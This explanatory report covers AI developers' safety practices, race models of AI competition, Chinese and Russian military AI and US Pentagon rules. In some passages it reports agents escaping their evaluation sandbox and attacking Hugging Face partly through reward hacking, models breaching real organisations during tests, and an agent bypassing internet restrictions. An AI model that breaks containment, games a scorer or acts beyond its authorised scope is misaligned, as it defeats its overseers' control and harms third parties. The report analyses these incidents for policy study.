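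These rates do not predict how the public version of Astra behaves, since its filters might block such an attack. They also depend on both inclination and ability. A model that tries and fails counts the same as one that never tries, so part of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may reflect greater skill, though the owner of the targeted system is mainly concerned with whether the attack succeeds.

In July 2026 something similar happened outside a simulation. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, a large group of its agents got out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated independently, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying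 to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. According to Colville, OpenAI named reward hacking as a primary cause.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The incident was a failure of containment and monitoring as well as alignment. OpenAI ranked second in both main assessments of safety practice. Anthropic, which ranked first, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

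No comparable incidents have come to light in China. The Straits Times reports no evidence that Chinese agents had independently escaped their operators' control. Colville found reports in Chinese developers' technical papers of agents exploiting network access that their sandboxes allowed, and sometimes crashing internal systems, but no admitted break-out from a properly secured sandbox. This is weak evidence of better containment, because Chinese companies must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and many withhold details of their internal tests. American companies have no comprehensive federal duty to disclose such incidents either, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed theirs.

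### Do the grades predict behaviour?

The grades fit the test results fairly well for refusals and hijacking. OpenAI and Anthropic have the highest grades and the most resistant models, Z.ai has a D- and a model with mixed results, and DeepSeek has an F and did worst in the 2025 tests. But this comparison covers only four companies, and it is partly circular because the Future of Life Institute used benchmark results when it graded current harms.

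The grades are much less useful for predicting whether a model will stay within its instructions. The best-documented breaches of real systems come from the two companies with the best grades. Their openness explains some of this, since a company that looks for incidents and publishes them will appear to have more. The way they use their models also contributes, since a developer that runs more than a thousand capable agents at once in cyber tests has more opportunities for an accident.

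Differences in capability also make the models' behaviour harder to compare. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. A model that cannot write such an exploit won't use one to leave its sandbox, however badly aligned it is. A weaker model's good behaviour may therefore not continue in its more capable successor. American officials estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind leading American systems in cyber ability.

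A company's grade also doesn't distinguish between its models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have the same developer, but Astra completed unrequested attacks more than four times as often in UK AISI's simulation. An armed force choosing a supplier could reasonably use the grades to judge how likely a company is to test its models and report problems. The force would still have to test a particular model with the tools, permissions and filters it intends to use to learn how that model will behave.

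## Why would a developer do less safety work?

A developer may do little safety work because it lacks the resources, doubts the danger, or fears that a rival will overtake it. Money and free tools can help a developer that lacks resources, and good evidence may persuade a sceptical one. But a developer that neglects safety work to keep up with competitors will probably keep doing so until they slow down too.

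### What safety work costs

Safety research uses the same chips as everything else, so a lab that does more of it has less computing power left for customers or for training its next model. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on safety, so economists who need a figure have to assume one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs and assumes that each puts half of its computing power into making models more capable and 5% into safety research.

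Developers also have to pay staff, outside testers and people who report flaws. Some of these costs hardly depend on a company's size. An internal audit costs a small company less than it costs a large one, but it takes a much bigger share of the small company's revenue.

Safety training gets more expensive as standards rise. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes that the cost of accidents falls as a power of the amount of safety data. If the cost is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, for example, a developer needs four times as much data to halve it. The first examples therefore reduce the cost the most, and a poor developer can afford basic training even if it can't match the leaders.

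Other parts of safety work are now cheap because researchers have published the main training methods and test sets such as Stanford's HELM Safety, which the Future of Life Institute uses in its index. A newcomer can copy the best clauses from other companies' frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues included specific suggestions for improvement with every score. Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek's model without funding or special access from DeepSeek. Human uplift trials are harder to do cheaply because they need many participants.

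A lack of resources cannot explain much of the difference in safety work among large companies. Amazon and NVIDIA are among the richest companies in the world, yet SaferAI gave their frameworks about half the score it gave Anthropic's. A lack of resources is a better explanation for small developers that adapt other companies' models.

### Developers that doubt the danger

Some developers, including Mistral's leaders, think the danger is exaggerated. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* includes Mistral's reply to its low grade. The company argues that its customers can add the controls their own work requires, and that it is itself a risk to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

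This is a real disagreement about which risk is larger, though this position also suits a company that publishes its models' weights. Mistral's answer works for a bank that wants controls, but not for someone who downloads a model to misuse it.

A developer can believe AI is dangerous and still not be cautious, and the usual explanation is competition. Axios reports that when the Future of Life Institute released its 2026 index, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies acknowledge great risks from superintelligence but "continue racing to build it".

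### A race with a known leader

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

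A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. That gamble is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The gamble is better whenever s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to Δ/e to stay ahead, unless Δ/e is 1 or more, in which case it can choose full safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

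| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 (full) | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model measures capability and safety on the same scale and assumes that full precautions remove all risk. The model is more useful for showing that a leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger or its rivals are less hostile.

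More competitors usually increase the danger. In one version of the model, no team knows any capability, including its own. If enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, while five teams would each choose 0.2. Knowledge of capabilities can also increase the danger. If the two teams learn each other's capabilities, the average risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because they may find that their capabilities are close and cut precautions to win.

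### Luck, waiting and hostile laggards

In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, so that a better score only improves a state's chance of winning. "Decisiveness" measures by how much. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches lead divided by enmity, as in the earlier model. When decisiveness is low, a state gains little by cutting corners, so it stays careful. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than secrecy, whereas they found secrecy safer in very decisive races between hostile states.

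They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was feasible, and the United States put far more money into building it and relatively less into safety. They chose this case to illustrate their model, so it is weak evidence that the model is right.

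In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, states can wait until they understand a technology better before they use it. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky version unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close will use a risky version while still behind, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a tie is the most dangerous position.

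Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can tempt states to deploy versions they would otherwise have avoided. This "risk compensation" can cancel or reverse the benefit when states have been holding back their riskiest technologies. Free safety tools might therefore reduce risk less than expected.

Companies can also react to one another over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both firms race if the risk of disaster is low, but racing is no longer stable if the risk is high. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can last. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide their newest capabilities until release, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

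This seems to conflict with the 2013 finding that information increases danger. The results differ because teams in the older model choose their safety level once, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use what they learn to respond to a rival's move. Real companies have many chances to respond, so the newer result probably describes them better.

### One careless developer among ten

Safety work is so unequal that a single developer can account for most of the risk. In a hypothetical group of ten developers whose accidents are independent, nine each have a 0.1% chance of a serious accident per year, and one has a 5% chance.

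| Case | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
|---|---|
| As described | 5.9% |
| The nine careful developers halve their risk | 5.4% |
| The careless developer halves its risk | 3.4% |

Even if the nine removed their risk altogether, a 5% risk would remain. On these numbers, a regulator with limited staff should start with the careless developer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues began with a model in which only the winner's precautions affect safety. They also considered races in which the loser's precautions matter too, and found that this can weaken the incentive to take them. A state's precautions slow it down but provide only part of its protection, because the rest depends on its rival. Suppose enmity is 0.9, neither state knows its own capability, and neither would choose full safety. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, the researchers' formula gives each state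 a safety level 45% lower than in the basic model.

The calculation for ten developers treats all accidents as equally bad, which may be its biggest fault. The most capable developers may pose the most risk however careful they are, because their systems could do the most damage. In this example, the nine careful developers contribute more expected harm than the careless one if each of their accidents does about six times as much damage as one of his. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the chance of disaster depends only on how far the most capable firm has moved ahead of safety research, so a careless firm that lags behind adds nothing to it.

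Whether leading or lagging developers pose the greater risk depends on the harm. An extortionist needs only a model that is good enough and easy to misuse, so the least careful supplier matters even if its model is a year old. Loss of control over a system with new abilities is more likely to begin at a leading developer, such as OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But laggards later acquire similar abilities and may still be careless, so regulators cannot safely ignore either group.

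### Why the leaders weakened their pledges

Anthropic had promised to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. A board member said the company preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

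The new policy relies on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside review. It also has an appendix on competitor-related commitments, which Anthropic kept through four later revisions up to July. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition closely resembles the race model, in which safety depends on the size of the lead.

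Anthropic gave two reasons for no longer binding itself to safety pauses, "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, those with "the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that passage. It also quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

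The argument has some force, but it could excuse almost any retreat on safety as long as one competitor is less careful. Gan's model only partly supports the argument. When one lab slows down, its rivals also slow somewhat, and the industry gets some of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. But the model doesn't test Anthropic's main claim, because it gives every lab the same safety effort, while Anthropic assumes that less careful developers would take its place.

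Some of the four companies that weakened their pledges cite conditions that depend on what competitors do, according to the Future of Life Institute. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators were involved.

Stelling and colleagues warned in 2025 that several companies' safety frameworks measure risk relative to competitors. Under such a framework, a company may accept a danger because a rival's model already poses it. If the rival applies the same rule, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy.

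### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

Within months of the policy change, several companies paused some of their work on their own. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

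In September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry need not slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

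These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition prevents any company from stopping while others continue. Several companies did stop, and OpenAI gave up a planned release. But the summer pauses lasted only weeks and covered only part of each company's work. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused after incidents, whereas Anthropic's old pledge was meant to stop training before any accident. A company that has just lost control of its agents has an obvious reason to pause, so its pause is weak evidence of what it would do if a test gave an early warning and a rival was close behind.

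Companies have been more cautious about promising a general slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause earlier in the year, but only if several companies in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms, and neither offered to stop first, according to the Future of Life Institute. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities. Leaders of other American AI firms supported him, as did more than 1,300 computer scientists in an open letter, Fudenberg and Koh report. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect established firms from competition.

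Gan estimates the effect of a common rule using a model in which three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. With the rule, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 4.1%. If the labs keep racing but each devotes 25% of its computing power to safety, the chance falls only to 53.6%.

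The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these percentages show how the model behaves and are not estimates of the real danger. They still suggest that safety spending may be a poor substitute for time. The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it would not slow the race.

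### Does an unsafe system punish its owner?

A common objection to all these models is that developers have selfish reasons to be careful. In reply to the 2013 paper, a contributor to *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that a system has to be safe in some respects to be useful, so a team that neglects safety will build something that fails its own users first.

This is partly right for everyday errors. Tsoy models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency pays for the mistake. Firms that prevent such errors have lower costs and can take business from rivals, so competition generally pushes them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

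A supplier can charge more for a safer model, but its customers keep part of the gain, so its incentives are weaker and it may invest too little in safety. Tsoy deliberately leaves catastrophic risks out of the analysis.

Self-interest also gives developers too little reason to do safety work when the harm falls on outsiders. If someone uses a model to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers and the developer may lose nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) notes that incentives are weakest when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A catastrophe would hurt both the developer and others. In Gan's model, each of three labs considers only a third of the danger its speed creates while getting all the benefit of being faster, so fear of disaster slows it somewhat, but not enough.

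People can also take large risks with their own payoffs when they compete. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a repeated game. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum risk was 90%.

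The experimenters predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. In a later analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had. The effect of falling behind was less certain, since it was significant in one full version of the analysis but not in another. These findings are exploratory, and volunteers playing a short game may behave differently from executives whose company is at stake.

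Governments may accept even larger risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful, finding in a model of two states that a moratorium is in each state's own interest once both think losing control would be bad enough compared with the gains from winning. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

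Even in this model, self-interest can fail to protect anyone. In one case, the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe, but the lagging state fears it less and keeps racing because it sees a chance to catch up.

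## What is known about safety work by Chinese developers and rival militaries?

Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Lawfare that many people in the United States worry China will cut corners on testing because it feels it has to catch up in military AI. This is how the laggard behaves in these race models. The evidence is uneven, since Beijing publishes detailed rules for commercial AI services but its armed forces disclose much less. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concluded that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the Chinese military has adopted AI.

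### What Chinese law requires

Rules issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China in 2023 require providers to register any generative model that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which usually includes chatbots offered to the Chinese public. The model must also pass a security assessment before release. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable.

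A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these goals into test criteria. It lists 31 categories of risk and covers everything from the collection of training data to monitoring after a model's release. The standard is formally only a recommendation. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

A Chinese developer may do more compulsory testing before release than an American one, because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. But the Chinese tests mostly concern what a model says and whether it treats people fairly, so they might not catch a model that can break out of its sandbox.

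China addresses severe AI risks mainly through guidance. A national standards committee and China's computer emergency team published the nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. It covers the spread of weapons of mass destruction, the loss of human control over AI, and the misuse of open models. A companion guide on emergencies, also from September 2025, sorts incidents into four levels of severity and recommends automated monitoring of model inputs and outputs.

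The Chinese government seems to take AI risks seriously. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and an October 2025 update to the Cybersecurity Law added provisions on monitoring and assessing AI risks. But Zhang and colleagues judge that measures to reduce catastrophic risk during research and development remain underdeveloped, and they want regulators to require tests for such risks. They have some reason to stress the gap because they are arguing for reform, but four of the six work at Chinese universities, and the Future of Life Institute reached a similar conclusion.

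The 2023 rules are also limited to public services. Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, as translated by the Emerging Technology Observatory, exempts companies, research institutions and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The article doesn't name the armed forces, but an army that runs a model on its own network isn't offering a public service. If a military unit downloads a commercial model, the public version has probably been through the content checks, but the rules don't require the unit to repeat them after it retrains the model.

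The exemption also covers work inside companies. If a Chinese company ran an evaluation like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, the 2023 rules would not apply to it, though other laws, such as the cybersecurity law, might.

### Promises and tests beyond the law

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including with alignment checks and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. An update in July 2025 added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Five more companies signed that version.

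DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results, so outsiders cannot assess this safety work.

The most detailed Chinese document on severe risks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It calls for stronger protection and more oversight when a model approaches a "yellow line". If the model crosses a "red line", the risk is unacceptable and further development or release may be limited. One red line for biology is crossed when a model makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework names the benchmarks developers should use to check for this. It sets similar thresholds for cyberattacks and loss of control.

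This framework is voluntary and similar in design to those of the American companies. The laboratory and Concordia AI offer it as an example for others to adopt, but DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai still had not published a framework in June 2026.

The laboratory has used the thresholds to test leading models. Its first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas, including biological and chemical risks, strategic deception and AI research that runs without human control. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) released version 1.5 of the report in February.

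Government-affiliated institutes also test models. In November 2025 one of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, reported on fifteen code-writing models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, and rated two high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from the models.

### What the People's Liberation Army has asked for

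The best evidence on China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), comes from its procurement requests. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, none of which concerns a major weapons system. The requests cover tools that find and track ships, submarines and satellites; software that predicts political events from news and social media; and a system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once. In some, the PLA asks for DeepSeek's models.

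Most of the budgets are small and many deadlines are only three to six months away, which leaves little time for thorough testing. Probasco and colleagues think many of these purchases are prototypes, meant to find out quickly what works. The same schedule would be worrying for a finished targeting system. Many requests also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which is a modest check on the supplier.

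Some requests set strict performance limits. One requires cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in ten million. Others are for systems that resist spoofing or detect hidden backdoors in software. The people who wrote them cared whether the product would work, but a performance limit in a tender doesn't show that anyone later measured the result.

In these requests, the PLA shows much less interest in safeguards against its own uses. One describes an "intelligent deepfake system" that could replace faces in videos, with a library of source material in at least ten languages. Another is for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. A supplier with ordinary usage restrictions would probably refuse both. The PLA appears to want reliable tools that will not refuse a task because of its purpose, which is also roughly what the United States asks for in its June memorandum.

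These documents are limited evidence because they leave out classified purchases and do not show which projects succeeded or how well the products performed. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual documents, so an outsider cannot easily check their reading.

In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, Cheung and Lau (2025) also found dozens of documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters counted a dozen PLA tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify all the tenders in the Jamestown study (Taipei Times, 2025). CSET's researchers have since reported requests for models from Alibaba, iFlytek and others. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's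 Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, they write that the Chinese military is "actively adopting" commercial language models. A request to deploy a model makes adoption likely but does not prove that the model was deployed.

Two uses are more concrete. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reports that in February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's technology and can drive itself on combat-support missions. "Runs on" could mean that a language model steers the vehicle or that it only interprets spoken orders, and the two would need very different tests. In March 2025 a general hospital of the PLA's Central Theatre Command announced that it was using a DeepSeek model to suggest treatment plans to doctors, a setting where a wrong answer that sounds confident can kill a patient.

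Many of the Chinese military's suppliers are companies little known abroad. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* analysed 338 organisations that won AI-related military contracts. Almost three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, and these won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Two-thirds of these firms were founded after 2010. But eleven of the fifteen biggest contract winners were state-owned companies or institutes with defence ties.

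### What the United States alleges

American officials go further than these records and accuse the companies themselves of helping the PLA. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny military ties, according to the Future of Life Institute. DeepSeek, Norinco and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions for its 2025 investigation.

| Company | Evidence of military use | US allegation | Company's response |
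|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | PLA tenders name its models; Norinco presented a vehicle that uses them | It willingly supports China's military and intelligence operations | No reply to Reuters |
| Alibaba | Reuters found one PLA tender that named Qwen; CSET reports further requests | It helps the Chinese military with operations against American targets | Denial, though no reply to Reuters in 2025 |
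| Z.ai | A security company infers that the PLA uses its models | It advances China's military modernisation | Denial |

The State Department made the allegation against DeepSeek. The Commerce Department made the one against Z.ai in January 2025, when it placed the company, then called Zhipu, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed firms. The claim about Alibaba comes from a White House memo that the press reported on in November 2025.

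The tenders are stronger evidence about the army than about the companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish model weights, so a military contractor can use their models without involving either company. To show that DeepSeek "willingly" helps the PLA, the State Department would need other evidence, such as a contract, staff working on a military project or data handed to an intelligence agency. A company that denies helping the army may also be telling the truth even if soldiers use its model every day.

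Recorded Future (2025), an American security company, judges it "very likely" that the PLA uses models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud for intelligence work, but it also lists models from Meta and OpenAI. The PLA's use of Meta's models would hardly show that Meta supports the Chinese army. "Very likely" is also an analyst's estimate and should not count as a record of use.

### What Chinese military writers worry about

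Chinese officers and engineers have written a lot about what could go wrong. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry wrote another 16.

Their worries are similar to those of American testers. They write that nobody can fully explain how neural networks reach their results, that small changes to an image can fool the networks, and that people may lose control of a system or trust it too much. Some fear that a faulty system could hit friendly troops or civilians, or start an unintended war. Others point to weak military standards, testing and evaluation inside the PLA.

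A lack of data makes testing harder for China in particular. It has not fought a war for more than four decades, so its engineers have little combat data for training or testing AI systems. Some authors say exercises are too small and too mild to stand in for battle. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that China's military still keeps some of its data on paper.

These writers generally want China to build military AI because they think it offers the best chance of catching up with the United States. They want it to be trustworthy for much the same reason, since an unreliable weapon may lose a battle. The race models leave out this selfish motive for safety work, which applies to a rival as much as to anyone. However, it covers only some of the harms. An army has strong reasons to stop a missile from hitting its own ships, but weaker ones to protect foreign civilians or to prevent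 misuse of a deepfake generator.

Bresnick does not claim that the writers he reviewed influence policy, and some of them may have known little about secret projects. They also wrote before the army began using DeepSeek's models. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) gives a more recent and more official view, based on a search of more than 145,000 articles in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces under Xi Jinping.

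Lim counted 45 articles in 2018 that explicitly gave the human commander the final say over AI, and 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI also grew quickly, so their share of all articles mentioning AI rose only from just under 5% to about 6%. One article, described in The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), sums up the doctrine as "humans plan and AI executes". That would still let a machine carry out a strike that a person had planned. The phrase gives little indication of how long the person would spend on the plan, or how closely anyone would watch the machine.

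PLA Daily also discusses technical faults. About 340 of the articles Lim searched connect AI with data quality or management, and 71 of them appeared in the first half of 2026. Some warn that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets, or that a system can score well in an evaluation and then perform badly in the field. According to the South China Morning Post, another article warned that AI systems that flatter their users could distort military assessments and confirm decisions commanders had already made.

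Lim found no article warning that if officers' false reports go into a decision-support system, the system will learn from them. Xi has removed five of the six men he appointed to the commission in 2022, and officers who have seen their superiors disappear have good reason to report only success. Military regulations from the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". The problem would mostly affect tools that use human reports, such as estimates of how ready a unit is, and would have less effect on a system that identifies submarines from sonar.

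Articles in an official newspaper show what the army is prepared to say in public, and Lim's keyword counts show how often it says so. Neither shows what testers do before a system enters service. But the articles are some evidence that Chinese officers care about reliability, since they discuss it often, to a Chinese audience, and sometimes in terms that embarrass their own side.

### Russia's combat drones

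Russia uses AI in its war against Ukraine, so Ukraine recovers some of the hardware. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, could search for and select targets by itself using an onboard Nvidia computer. If so, the V2U is an autonomous weapon system by the Pentagon's definition. The claim comes from Russia's opponent, but recovered drones make at least the hardware easier to check.

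Investigators can identify a drone's chips from its wreckage, but not how many trial flights came before or how often the software confused a tractor with a military truck. At the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, Russia has argued that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes, but it could hold that position whether it tests its weapons carefully or hardly at all.

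Russian engineers also get feedback from combat that their Chinese counterparts lack. They can see which drones miss and change the software within weeks. This may make the drones more effective, but it is a poor substitute for testing them before use, because an operator may never learn that a drone struck the wrong people.

### Sverdlovsk and the meaning of silence

Secret state programmes have failed at safety before. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but was secretly violating it. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized hospital records. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson later showed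 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

The laboratory did some safety work. According to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet programme who was not there at the time, staff had removed a clogged air filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. If he is right, the laboratory had filtering equipment but its maintenance routine failed. Secrecy then made the accident worse by keeping the source from doctors, and it prevented other laboratories from openly learning from what happened.

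A single disaster like the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak cannot show how often secret programmes are careless, because a secret laboratory that never had an accident would attract no attention. AI failures might also be harder to trace. The deaths in Sverdlovsk occurred downwind of the leak, but a bad recommendation from a decision-support system could look like an ordinary human mistake.

A developer's silence about its safety tests is stronger evidence of carelessness when careful developers are much more likely to publish than careless ones. Suppose an analyst initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If, to use invented numbers, 60% of careful companies publish their safety tests and only 10% of careless ones do, a company's silence lowers the chance that it is careful from 50% to about 31%. If a military programme would publish with a probability of 2% when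 careful and 1% when careless, its silence leaves the chance at almost exactly 50%. DeepSeek sells a public service and could gain customers by publishing its tests, so its silence counts somewhat against it. The PLA would probably keep its test results secret whether they were good or bad, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

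## What safety work does the United States military require of its own AI?

The United States publishes much more about how it tests military AI than China or Russia does. Its most detailed rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive requires testing for weapons with autonomous functions, and high-level approval for some of them. It doesn't cover most of the AI that American forces use every day, which falls under looser guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the Pentagon had finished only a little over half of the work needed to carry out that guidance.

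### Which weapons the directive covers

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in combat. A weapon's category depends on how narrowly a person has chosen the target. A missile is semi-autonomous if an operator sends it at a particular formation of tanks, but a drone is autonomous if the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, because the directive treats a model of tank as a type of target, not a specific group.

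Both kinds of weapon must be tested, but only some weapons need approval from senior officials. The table applies these rules to invented examples.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Is senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Gun on a crewed ship that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Yes | No |
| Missile sent at one enemy formation that an operator chose | Yes | No |
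| Drone that searches an area for any tank of a given model and attacks it | Yes | Yes, twice |
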